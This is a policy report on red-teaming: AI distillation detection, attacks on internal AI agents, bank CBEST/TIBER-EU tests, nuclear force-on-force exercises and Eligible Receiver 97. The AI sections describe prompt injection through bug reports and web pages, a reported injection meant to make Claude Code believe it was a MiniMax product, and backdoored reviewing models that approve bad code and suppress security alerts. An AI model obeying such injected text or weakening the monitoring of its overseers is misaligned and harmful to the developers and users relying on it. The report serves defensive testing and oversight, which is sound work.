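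That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Plenty of honest programmers use a model more than that, so a developer that looks at one account at a time could miss the whole campaign, although some accounts may have been much busier than the average.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The companies went through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers, some of which remove information about who is asking. When a developer blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another. MiniMax also tried to use prompt injection to convince Anthropic's coding agent, Claude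 Code, that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also repeat Anthropic's February report of MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so the advisory isn't fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's account. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

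The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and prompts, share information with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which might mean including less reasoning. They advise against telling the suspects about the changes, because the suspects would then switch to another route, but recommend telling legitimate safety researchers. This could harm honest customers mistaken for distillers, who would pay for worse answers and have no way to find out.

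### Testing whether a developer can detect distillation

A realistic test would give the red team a budget, a set of accounts and a harmless skill to copy, such as solving school maths problems. The team would collect answers, train a small model on them and delete it after the test. The control group would record how many answers the team got before the blue team noticed, how many of the accounts the blue team found, and how much traffic resumed after it blocked them. The control group would also measure how much the small model improved, since an undetected campaign is less of a threat if it improves the model only a little.

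Published detection results vary a great deal with the test. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that compares the mix of topics in batches of 1,500 queries with the mix in past ordinary traffic. It raised false alarms on 0.3 per cent of ordinary batches. It caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker, but only 59 per cent of batches in which 5 per cent of the queries came from an attacker.

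In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested the same method on week after week of real chat traffic. It raised false alarms in 11.6 per cent of cases, although Khilar had set the target rate at 1 per cent. The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary batches at random from one pool, while real users change their interests and often act together. For example, a homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems in the same week.

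Khilar's own detectors look for groups of accounts whose questions shift in the same direction. On 17 weeks of traffic that Khilar hadn't used to design them, they caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with about 2 per cent false alarms. When the attacker mixed in ordinary questions, only one detector still worked, catching campaigns in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks. In this experiment, the campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small model at most 42 per cent as much as an easily detected campaign did.

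These results came from small groups in which the attacker controlled at least 14 per cent of the accounts. When the share fell to 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. An attacker with 50 accounts among 100,000 would control 0.05 per cent. A developer that tested its detector only on a small sample of traffic could badly misjudge how it would perform on the full service.

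The test also needs innocent customers who look suspicious. In Khilar's experiments, groups running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts triggered one detector in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as distillation did. The control group could add a dummy customer who benchmarks the model and see whether the company blocks that customer or starts giving them worse answers.

Such a test takes months because an attacker who starts slowly can get the campaign counted as normal traffic, and Khilar's detectors set their thresholds from at least the previous eight weeks of data. Measuring the false alarm rate is also slow, since even 24 weeks without a false alarm would show only that the weekly rate is probably below 12 per cent.

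Khilar assumed that the attacker had hidden every other link between the accounts, which real attackers may not manage. Anthropic traced the three campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods. Given 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found nearly all the rest, although it was also given the campaign's size. An exercise could first give the blue team only the questions, then add payment and network records, to see how much each contributes.

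### AI agents inside the company

Developers usually use their strongest models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months. These models often have access to private code, training systems, weights and security controls. Some employees also use versions without the usual refusals. A red team that tested only the public service would miss this internal use.

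Delaney and colleagues consider two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses one. For each, they ask companies to report on means, motive and opportunity. They mostly exclude outside attackers, reasoning that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. But an outsider may not need to steal the model. If an agent reads public bug reports and can start training runs, someone could use a bug report to mislead it.

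A red team should treat an agent's account like an employee's. It can begin with an assumed breach, in which the team already has the agent's login. RAND would allow 20 people to copy the weights at SL3. If each of them runs ten agents under their own login, another 200 programs can copy the weights, and a count of staff would miss them. Giving each agent its own account, with only the permissions its task needs, lets the developer see which agents have this access.

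Testers can place a harmless instruction in material the agent reads for its work, such as a bug report or experiment log, and see whether the agent follows it. They can also replace the agent with a model told to misbehave, for example by copying a dummy weights file while it does its normal job. This tests the company's monitoring even if no one knows whether the real model would ever misbehave this way. Banerjee and Aarne call the general approach AI control. It focuses on blocking harmful actions as they happen, because a developer may never be certain that a model is sound.

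Agents can also weaken the rule that two people must approve a change. If one agent writes the code and another copy of the same model reviews it, a backdoor in that model could affect both the code and the review. Delaney and colleagues note that companies are starting to use models for code review and security monitoring, so an attacker who hijacks one might also suppress security alerts. The red team should record whether a human or only a model reviewed each harmless but improper change it submits.

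California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for their plans. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice are expected to protect against theft or sabotage by their own models. Delaney and colleagues want companies to include security tests in their risk reports. They would send the part on insider threats to regulators confidentially, because that part could help a malicious employee.

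### Which weaknesses a patch can fix

Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software, so they can usually find and correct faulty ones. A model learns its behaviour from data, so a fault in that behaviour may have no single place to correct. The same exercise will probably find weaknesses in both the software and the model's learned behaviour.

| Finding | Kind of weakness | What the developer can do |
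|---|---|---|
| A server loads an unsigned model | Ordinary software | Make the server refuse it |
| One employee can change the system prompt | Ordinary software | Enforce a second approval |
| An agent's login opens systems it doesn't need | Ordinary permissions | Remove the extra access |
| An agent obeys instructions in a web page | Learned behaviour | Train it further and limit what it can do |
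| A reviewing model approves harmful code | Learned behaviour | Retrain it and add a human reviewer |

For the first three, testers can repeat the attack after the fix and expect it to fail every time. Testing a fix to learned behaviour takes many more attempts. If further training cuts the success rate of a prompt injection from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. An attacker might also find wording that works better than the wording tested. Limiting the agent's permissions is often more dependable, since an agent that can't send email can't forward a document even if an injection succeeds.

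Distillation is harder to classify because the model is working as intended. It gives customers good answers, and a rival can use those same answers to train its own model. The developer can make collecting answers slower and more expensive, or it can keep its best model off the public service. Delaney and colleagues expect that some companies may withhold models that speed up AI research, in which case their most capable systems would be used internally with little outside testing.

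## Supervised attack tests at banks

British financial regulators have arranged realistic attacks on banks since 2014, under a scheme called CBEST. Private security companies attack each bank's live systems, and almost none of its staff know about the test until it is over. The Bank of England runs the scheme with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in 2018. Countries that adopt it run their own versions, such as TIBER-NL in the Netherlands. These tests became compulsory for some firms in January 2025, when the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply. DORA calls them threat-led penetration tests, but by NIST's definitions they are closer to red-team exercises. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated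 Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, which follows TIBER-EU closely.

### Which firms take part

In Britain, regulators choose most of the firms that are tested. They can also ask for a test after a security incident, and a firm can volunteer, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the web edition of its 2024 guide for participants.

DORA mostly selects firms by type and size. Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) lists the main groups, including systemically important banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, and significant insurers and trading venues. Authorities can excuse a firm that meets the size criteria if its overall risk doesn't justify a test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says the large banks the ECB supervises should expect a test at least every three years, although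 the ECB can change the interval.

The bank pays for the test under both schemes. It hires one company to research likely attackers and a team of testers to carry out the attack. Large banks under ECB supervision must use outside testers. Some other firms can use their own staff, but DORA requires outside testers for at least every third test.

### One test from start to finish

A test begins by identifying the bank's most important functions. DORA counts a function as critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. Payment processing would be an example. In CBEST the regulator proposes the services to test, and the bank identifies the systems behind them. In TIBER-EU the bank proposes the functions, usually no more than ten, and a test manager from the supervising authority checks the choice. The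 bank then sets at least one flag for each system. A flag is an agreed target whose capture proves that the attack worked, such as access to an account that can approve payments.

A small control group of senior people at the bank runs the test. It includes people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so they can step in before a worried colleague calls the police. Everyone who knows about the test uses a code name for the bank. The blue team, which here means all the staff and suppliers who haven't been told, has to respond as it would to a real attack.

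The research company then writes an intelligence report on the bank. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), it looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, employees' posts that reveal useful information, and anything about the bank for sale on criminal websites. The company also works out which attackers are most likely to target the bank and how they operate. The bank can help by describing its systems, since a real attacker might spend months learning the same things. If the researchers find a dangerous security flaw, a British bank can fix it immediately, and the testers can later act as if it were still there.

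The testers turn this research into scenarios. TIBER-EU requires at least three, which together must cover attacks on the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One may be a "scenario-X", which can use methods not yet seen in a real attack. CBEST planners must always consider a malicious insider and an attack through a supplier.

The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks under TIBER-EU and DORA. The testers report to the control group and the test manager every week, and the control group can stop them if they might damage something. If one way in fails, the testers can try another, as long as the control group and test manager approve any change to the plan.

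Testers sometimes get stuck because the defences are good or because they have less time than a real attacker. The control group can then give them a "leg-up", such as a login or access to the internal network, and record that it did so. This lets the bank test its inner defences even if the outer ones held. If the blue team catches the testers, they can sometimes resume the attack, which is called "catch-and-release".

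When the attack ends, the control group tells the blue team that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the blue team then writes its own, matching its records to each step of the attack. The two sides then replay the attack together. If the testers moved to a new server at two in the morning, for example, the blue team can check whether an alarm went off, whether anyone read it and what that person did next. The testers can explain what they would have tried with more time.

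A second joint session, called purple teaming because it combines the red and blue teams, covers attacks that the testers didn't try or couldn't finish. Both sessions must take place within ten weeks of the end of the attack.

The bank then writes a remediation plan that lists each weakness, its underlying cause, the proposed fix, who is responsible and when they should finish. Under TIBER-EU and DORA, the authority then issues an attestation confirming that the bank carried out the test properly. It records the dates, the functions covered and any that the testers didn't reach. The attestation doesn't certify that the bank is secure, so a bank can receive one even if its defences failed badly. The authority may withhold it if the bank warned its blue team in advance.

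CBEST has no fixed minimum length, but the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives rough times for each phase. The table compares these with the European times.

| Phase | CBEST (indicative) | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Intelligence and scenarios | 10 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | Part of the attack phase | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
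| Reports, replay and remediation plan | 4 weeks, for the remediation plan and debrief | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's time to assess the reports |

The CBEST phases add up to 34 weeks, but the regulators say that tests take 9 to 12 months on average. A European bank that used the maximum time allowed for preparation and closing, and the minimum for the attack, would need 62 to 65 weeks. In Britain, the regulator then follows the repair of any weaknesses for another 6 to 12 months, or longer if necessary.

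### Who sees the report

The testers' full report goes to the control group, which passes it to the blue team and the authority. In Britain, the bank first removes names, internet addresses, server names and similar details from the regulator's copy. The regulator can then see that a bank stores passwords badly without learning which server holds them. The regulator also warns banks against removing more than necessary.

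For a large bank in the euro area, the ECB's regular supervisors assess the results and the remediation plan. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to involve test managers in supervising the same bank during the test, partly to encourage learning. But the ECB also describes the test as a supervisory tool. A bank that expects its supervisor to use the results against it has a reason to choose easy targets, so someone independent has to approve the scope.

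Neither scheme gives a pass or fail mark. The public never sees the results for a particular bank, only summaries of what the tests found across many firms.

### What the latest British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), last updated in January 2026, covers 13 tests. The testers mostly imitated states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios were attacks through suppliers, deception of staff and insider attacks.

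The report counts 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as getting into a system or taking over a more powerful account, so a single attack can include many. The total can't show how good the defences were without the number of failed attempts.

The regulators grouped the weaknesses into five areas:

- **Systems and data.** Some firms hadn't installed security fixes or had set up their computers inconsistently. Others didn't encrypt stored data well enough.
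- **Passwords and access.** Testers found weak passwords, passwords stored as ordinary text, and accounts with more access than they needed.
- **Detection.** Poorly adjusted alarms missed the early stages of attacks, and some firms struggled to notice data leaving.
- **Network separation.** Testers could move too easily between systems. Some firms hadn't properly separated the systems where they develop software from the ones that serve customers.
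- **Staff.** Employees fell for deceptive messages and kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some help desks gave callers access with little or no check on who they were.

These weaknesses are all ordinary, even though the scenarios included highly capable states. The NSA reported similar findings from its automated tests of defence contractors, but these are large financial firms with far more to spend on security. An AI developer would be unwise to assume that its own passwords are better managed.

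Firms' self-assessments were more favourable than the test findings. As part of each test, a firm rates its ability to collect and use information about attackers, and an outside company reviews the scores. The self-assessed scores exceeded the firms' targets in every category. Understanding attackers is a different skill from storing passwords securely, but the contrast is a good reason to test defences instead of relying on questionnaires.

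The 2024 guide had already said that earlier tests showed the importance of basic security, and that is also the main point of the newer results. This could mean that CBEST isn't improving the sector much, that the regulators tested different firms, or that attackers keep finding new instances of the same mistakes. The published themes don't show which explanation is right, because they don't follow the same firms from one test to the next. But the Bank of England says that quick fixes often leave the underlying problem in place, and it advises firms to check that each repair has reduced the risk.

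### How one bank's test helps the others

The regulators publish the themes so that firms can learn from tests they didn't take. For example, a small insurer can read that attackers often get in through help desks and check its own. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) says the aim is to benefit the whole financial sector, and its *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) says the regulators also use the lessons to set their own priorities. The latest report links each weakness to the relevant part of a standard NIST security framework, so firms can more easily find advice on fixing it.

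GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre contributes what it knows about real attackers. In the latest report, it describes how the criminal group Scattered Spider persuaded help desks to reset passwords, and how Volt Typhoon, which has targeted critical infrastructure in the United States, used genuine logins to stay inside networks.

European authorities can also pass anonymised findings to a centre at the ECB, which combines them to show patterns across the sector. Regulators in both places can do this because they have results from many firms. If a weakness turns up in nine of 13 tests rather than just one, it is probably a problem for the industry and not one bank's mistake.

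### What AI developers lack

The ECB has the legal power to make a large bank take a test, reject the testers the bank wants to hire and make the bank repeat a test that breaks the rules. No American or British agency has comparable powers over AI developers. Under the EU's code of practice, no official sits in on a developer's red-team exercise to approve the targets and check that nobody has warned the blue team.

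A scheme can start without those powers. TIBER-EU began nearly seven years before DORA applied, and its authorities still offer voluntary tests. A firm that volunteers has some reason to follow the rules, because the test manager can refuse an attestation, and other countries would then not recognise the test. Governments could give AI developers a similar reason by asking for an attestation before buying a model. The ECB designed TIBER-EU so that countries could extend it to other sectors, such as telecommunications and utilities. A European country could adapt it for a willing AI developer, but would need officials who understood both security testing and model training.

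The small number of frontier developers is a harder problem because it makes published findings difficult to anonymize. If a report on 13 banks mentions a badly protected server, readers can't easily tell which bank owns it. With four AI developers, they would have a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and a detail about a particular chip or cloud provider might identify the developer. Supervisors could combine several years of tests or leave out more detail, but either would make the findings less useful to other developers.

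AI developers also lack a pool of testers accredited for the parts of the work specific to AI. The Bank of England requires testers to hold qualifications from CREST, an industry body that sets exams in threat intelligence and simulated attacks. A developer could hire these testers to attack its office network, help desk and cloud accounts, but their qualifications don't show that they know how to poison a dataset or tamper with a saved model. Even in finance, the EU rules allow for cases where a firm can't find testers who meet every requirement, so the shortage would probably be much worse for AI.

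The way banks choose what to test would also need to change. Both schemes focus on services whose disruption would cause serious harm. But copying a model's weights doesn't disrupt a service, a backdoored model may work perfectly for almost every customer, and a training run isn't a service to customers. A supervisor that applied the banking definitions word for word could leave out the parts of the development pipeline that most need testing. It would be better to choose systems based on the harm that would follow if someone stole or secretly changed them.

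Other parts, namely the control group, the leg-ups and the joint replay, would transfer with little change because they don't depend on anything special about banks. The three compulsory types of scenario would also be useful, because they would stop a developer from testing only for theft. At least one scenario would have to involve tampering, and a scenario-X could cover a kind of poisoning that nobody has yet seen outside a laboratory.

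### Cost and the risk to live services

A test needs two outside providers and a lot of senior staff time, and the ECB says this expense is why tests are usually three years apart. The ECB describes each test as a snapshot. A bank may replace some of its systems in three years, but its main business will probably be much the same. An AI developer could train several generations of models and move into new data centres in that time, so a three-year-old result might be a very poor guide to its current defences.

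Attacking live systems can also cause damage. The ECB warns of crashes, interrupted services and lost, altered or leaked data. It tells banks to make sure beforehand that they can restore their systems from backups, and forbids testers from making uncontrolled changes to data. In CBEST, the control group can stop testers once they reach a position from which they could do serious damage.

An AI developer could use the same rule to test access to its training data. The testers would show that they could change the data, but they wouldn't change it. This would reveal a weakness in the access controls without endangering the training run, but the developer would need a replica to test whether the filters would catch poisoned data.

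Banks also find it difficult to test infrastructure they rent. The ECB recommends that banks write permission for testing into their contracts with technology suppliers. Banks that share a supplier can take part in a pooled test if the supplier is willing, but the ECB expects this only in exceptional cases. AI developers that share a cloud provider could also pool their tests, so that the provider would not face a separate test for each customer. The developers would first have to agree on who could see the results.

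### Reliance on private testers

A bank chooses and pays its own testers, who may be tempted to go easy on it or soften their report in order to be hired again. The Bank of England requires testers to tell the regulator if a bank leaves weak systems out of the test, warns its security staff or presses for a better result. It also wants banks to change testers between tests, and says regulators will ask why if they don't. Changing testers also brings in new methods, since each testing company has its favourite ways of breaking in.

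Private testers also aren't allowed to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, as a foreign intelligence service might, and they have far less time. Ten testers working for 12 weeks would put in 120 person-weeks. An attacker at RAND's OC4 grade has about 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, which is more than 40 times as much. The bank test is closer to OC3. Leg-ups make up for some of the missing time by sparing testers the months it can take to get a first login, but they don't provide an intelligence service's secret tools or intercepted messages.

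Intelligence agencies help with some of the research on threats. The National Cyber Security Centre sends British firms warnings based partly on information that isn't available elsewhere, and the ECB suggests that a national intelligence agency check the general threat report that research companies use as a starting point. Neither arrangement requires the agency to see a bank's test results, so a similar one would suit an AI developer wary of the NSA.

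## Mock assaults on nuclear plants

Since 1991, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has arranged mock armed attacks on commercial nuclear plants. In these force-on-force inspections, a team with laser weapons tries to reach the equipment that keeps a reactor safe, and the plant's guards try to stop them. As of 2020, the NRC knew of no other federal regulator that did this at private companies, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*.

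The NRC decides which attackers to imitate at every nuclear plant, and the law requires each plant to be able to stop them. In a bank test, the bank's own researchers make that decision.

### The threat a plant must withstand

The NRC sets the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics in a written description called the design basis threat. The public version describes several well-trained people with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider, but the exact figures are secret. Plants must also be ready for a vehicle bomb and an attack from the water. Two factories that handle weapons-usable uranium must guard against theft as well as sabotage.

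The threat that plants must defend against has never included an attack from the air. A 1967 rule also exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", such as a foreign government. NRC officials said the rule was written with a Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind.

In 2003 the NRC enlarged the threat that plants must be able to defend against. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a generally logical process in which NRC analysts based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells. But the analysts dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected, partly because of the cost of defending against them. NRC officials attributed the changes to further study of the intelligence. The commissioners then removed two more weapons, without any written criteria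 for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop.

### How an exercise works

NRC inspectors spend two separate weeks at the plant. In the first, they tour the site, play out attacks on a model of it and write the scenarios, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers then rehearse, and the plant's operator can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the defined threat.

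The mock attack takes place in the second week. The plant needs two guard forces for it, one to fight the attackers and one to keep protecting the reactor. The attackers and defenders fire blanks, and lasers on the guns and sensors on the participants record the hits.

The attackers try to reach a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. If they simulate destroying all of it, the NRC rates the exercise "ineffective". If they destroy only part, it is "marginal". An exercise is "indeterminate" if the simulation went so wrong that nobody can tell who won.

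The attackers are only partly independent. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one of the two standing teams, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. To limit the conflict of interest, the NRC writes the scenarios, supplies the laser equipment and, with its military advisers, supervises the teams.

When an exercise exposes a weakness, NRC inspectors stay at the plant until it has temporary protection in place, such as extra guards. The NRC (2013) explained in a blog post that it then reviews the operator's long-term plan and may issue violations.

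### Failures and advance notice in the 1990s

By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of them had failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown. Lyman (2026), who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the embarrassed industry then pushed the agency to end the programme, which it did that summer. He adds that the NRC had to bring the programme back after the former Navy SEAL who led the tests objected and other staff leaked their concerns to the press.

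The plants had failed despite plenty of time to prepare. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) covers 80 exercise reports from 1991 to 2001 and finds that plants received up to 12 months' notice, which many used to add guards, fences or training. Of the 45 plants recorded as having strengthened their defences, 10 (22 per cent) failed at least one mock attack, compared with 19 (54 per cent) of the 35 that relied on their normal defences.

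This is good evidence that advance notice made the results look better. The size of the effect is uncertain because plants chose whether to prepare and the reports left out some of the preparation. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 plants tested had used more guards than their security plans required, by 80 per cent on average. At that rate, a plant whose plan called for ten guards would have used 18 for the exercise and could go back to ten afterwards.

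The attackers were also weaker than real ones. They were off-duty guards, guards from other plants, and managers, none of them trained in terrorist tactics. Some had an interest in their own plant winning. Most exercises used rubber guns, so referees had to guess who had been shot. The NRC never tested plants against some of the abilities that its own definition of the threat gave attackers. The official in charge said that using them all would have let the attackers win too often and might have ended the programme, which was a reasonable fear after the events of 1998.

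The NRC was also slow to give feedback, taking an average of 98 days to send a plant its report. The plant then had an average of 51 more days to make permanent repairs. The NRC complained that GAO was describing the past and overstating minor problems.

### Stronger exercises after 2001

The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and restarted them in full in November 2004. The new exercises used trained attackers, laser equipment and a larger defined threat, and the NRC cut plants' advance notice to 8 to 12 weeks. In 2005, Congress required an exercise at every plant at least once every three years, up from about once every eight years. It also told the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could affect the result.

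GAO staff observed one of the new inspections at a plant with cameras, bullet-resistant guard posts and a barrier of boulders. Attackers got inside the inner fence in all three mock attacks and reached their targets in two. In those two, once guards had accounted for as many attackers as the defined threat allowed, they left their outdoor posts, and a hole in the fence went uncovered. The guards were relying on that limit, but a real enemy could have sent more people.

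The NRC made the operator install extra equipment before the inspectors left, and scheduled a second inspection. The operator said it spent $37 million over the next six months on changes that included raising guard posts, demolishing buildings that attackers could hide behind and putting more guards inside. The plant passed the second inspection.

GAO also saw ways that guards could learn about an attack in advance. One employee's gestures during a safety check may have revealed that evening's target, and attacks tended to begin soon after the agreed start time. The exercises ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so a plant with a strong outer fence might never have its inner defences tested. Bank testers avoid this problem by using "leg-ups", which are help given to a blocked attack team so that it can continue to the next stage.

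### Results and secrecy

The Congressional Research Service (2012) gives results for the early years of the new programme, and the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives them for 2025.

| Period | Tests | Failures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1998 | 57 plants | 27 plants | Lyman |
| 1991–2001 | 80 exercise reports | 29 with at least one failure | GAO |
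| 2004–2010 | 136 inspections, usually of three attacks each | 10 attacks | Congressional Research Service |
| 2025 | 33 exercises in 18 inspections | 2 ineffective, 1 marginal | NRC |

The rows measure different things, so they don't give a precise trend. But failures became much rarer while the attackers became more capable, which suggests that the plants' defences improved. There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year. Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 per cent of plants a year, which is about right for most of those years, although there were no failures in 2020 or 2024.

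The public sees very little beyond these totals. The NRC keeps the schedule, the scenarios and the details of each weakness secret, and sends Congress a fuller, non-public version of the annual report. It publishes a colour rating for most security findings, but the colour alone does not reveal that an exercise was ineffective. In every ineffective exercise since 2018, mock attackers destroyed everything they needed to, yet the resulting rating was green, the lowest level, which means "very low" significance.

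### The move to exercises run by the operator

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided to hand the exercises over to plant operators after the current cycle ends in 2028, with the NRC observing (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Until then, inspectors will run one exercise per inspection, and the operator can play a larger part in writing the scenario.

In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom defended the change. He said that the NRC will still choose the target and that operators will make the scenarios more realistic because they know their plants better. The agency is also dropping labels such as "ineffective", which Groom thinks encouraged both sides to worry about winning instead of learning.

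The argument about labels is reasonable, since British and European bank tests don't have a pass mark either. But in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC's own staff warned that a larger role for operators could make oversight look less independent, and that operators might seem less accountable for fixing problems. The staff had also wanted two exercises per inspection, because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack. Without formal outcomes, the annual report will have to change too, so Congress and the public may no longer get a count of failures.

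Lyman calls the plan "legally dubious", given the 2005 law, and says the staff never offered the commissioners the option of only observing. The industry had proposed a very similar plan before September 2001. In the 1990s, plants did better when they had more control over the conditions of the test, which supports his concern.

### The break-in at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, painted slogans on its outer wall and hammered on it. The Energy Department's inspector general reported the following month that guards inside had heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months.

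The Energy Department owns Y-12, so the NRC doesn't inspect it. The department's exercises were tougher than the NRC's had been in the 1990s. GAO reported in 2003 that department rules called for an exercise at every site each year, with trained attackers who simulated the full defined threat and often more. These exercises did not keep the camera working, and the inspector general said that neither the contractor's own checks nor federal oversight had caught the early signs of trouble.

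The activists never got inside the building, so they didn't test its inner defences. But they did test how guards behave on a night when they expect nothing to happen, which a scheduled exercise can't do. The inspector general also criticised the site for relying too much on temporary measures instead of repairs. Any plant could fall into the same habit if it uses extra guards to cover a weakness until the operator fixes it.

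### What would work for AI developers

No American law requires an AI developer to withstand a particular level of attacker, and the EU's code of practice lets each developer set its own security goal. A defined threat would give the red team and the developer a common standard. Defining one would also mean deciding who is responsible for defending against foreign states. If lawmakers copied the rule that exempts nuclear plants from defending against enemies of the United States, they would exclude the attackers that matter most in a national security exercise.

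They could instead require developers to stop attackers up to, say, OC3, and have the government help with anything stronger. GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC had approved a voluntary version of this idea, in which plants that clearly won their first two mock attacks could face a harder one. Whoever writes the AI standard should keep the threat analysts away from the companies that would pay for the defences, as GAO recommended for the NRC. The red team should also sometimes exceed the standard without warning, so that defenders keep looking after they have found the expected number of intruders.

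Another Energy Department rule that would suit AI developers well allows sites to strengthen their defences before an exercise but requires them to make the improvements permanent. Developers also have less need for advance notice than nuclear plants, which must arrange a second guard force and make sure nobody shoots a tester. A red team can attack a company's network without warning the blue team, although anyone testing a building with armed guards would still need precautions.

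The target set is much harder to transfer to AI developers. Suppose a plant's target set is three pumps, and attackers have an even chance of destroying each one. They need to destroy all three, so if the chances are independent, they succeed one time in eight. Now suppose a developer keeps three copies of a model's weights, and a thief has the same independent chance of reaching each. The thief needs only one, and so succeeds seven times in eight. Redundancy, which makes a reactor safer, therefore makes a model easier to steal. A developer would have to list every copy, along with the signing keys and accounts that could be used to tamper with the model, and the list would change every week.

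A nuclear plant's operators can tell when an attack has succeeded. Even if the attackers steal uranium, accountants can find the loss by measuring how much is left. Thieves who copy a model's weights leave the original file in place, so an AI exercise has to continue after the theft to test whether the blue team detects it.

Mock assaults also leave out most of the computer security that an AI developer depends on. At American nuclear plants in 2025, cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings, and force-on-force inspections produced five. The NRC expects the cybersecurity figure to fall as the plants' programmes mature, and it is also reducing cybersecurity inspections from one every two years to one every three.

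## Red teams against military and government networks

In June 1997, an NSA red team broke into US military computer networks as part of Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which Americans played hostile foreign powers and attacked their own government. Most of the details stayed secret for two decades. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified documents and a video, which the National Security Archive at George Washington University has put online.

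The red team played hackers from North Korea, Iran and Cuba who wanted to force Washington to change its policies toward those countries. In the first part of the scenario, the hackers attacked the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight American cities. In the second, they attacked the military's phones, fax machines and computers, first at Pacific Command and then at the Pentagon. The documents also revealed a third part involving physical attacks. North Korean commandos seized a ship, and other attackers struck satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii and took four civilians hostage.

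The testers really did break into Defense Department networks, using off-the-shelf equipment and tools that were easy to find on the internet. The attacks on the power grid happened only on paper, although Martelle says the team showed that it could compromise civilian networks too. Martelle thinks role-players staged the hijacking on a real ship at sea.

The defenders did badly. Keith Abernethy, who ran the red team's targeting, said in the video that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that his team had used only about 30 per cent of what it could have. According to the video, the break-ins significantly affected commanders' ability to direct their forces. But this is mostly the attackers' own account, and too much of the record is still secret for outsiders to check how far the team got.

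Marine Major General Byron also reported that it was hard to tell a crime from a deliberate attack, and so to decide whether the military or law enforcement should respond. The same problem arose outside an exercise a few months later, in early 1998, when intruders hit nearly two dozen military computer systems while President Clinton was preparing to send troops to the Persian Gulf. People commonly assumed Saddam Hussein was responsible, according to *Nervous System*, a column by the consulting firm BRG. The intruders turned out to be teenagers in California and Israel.

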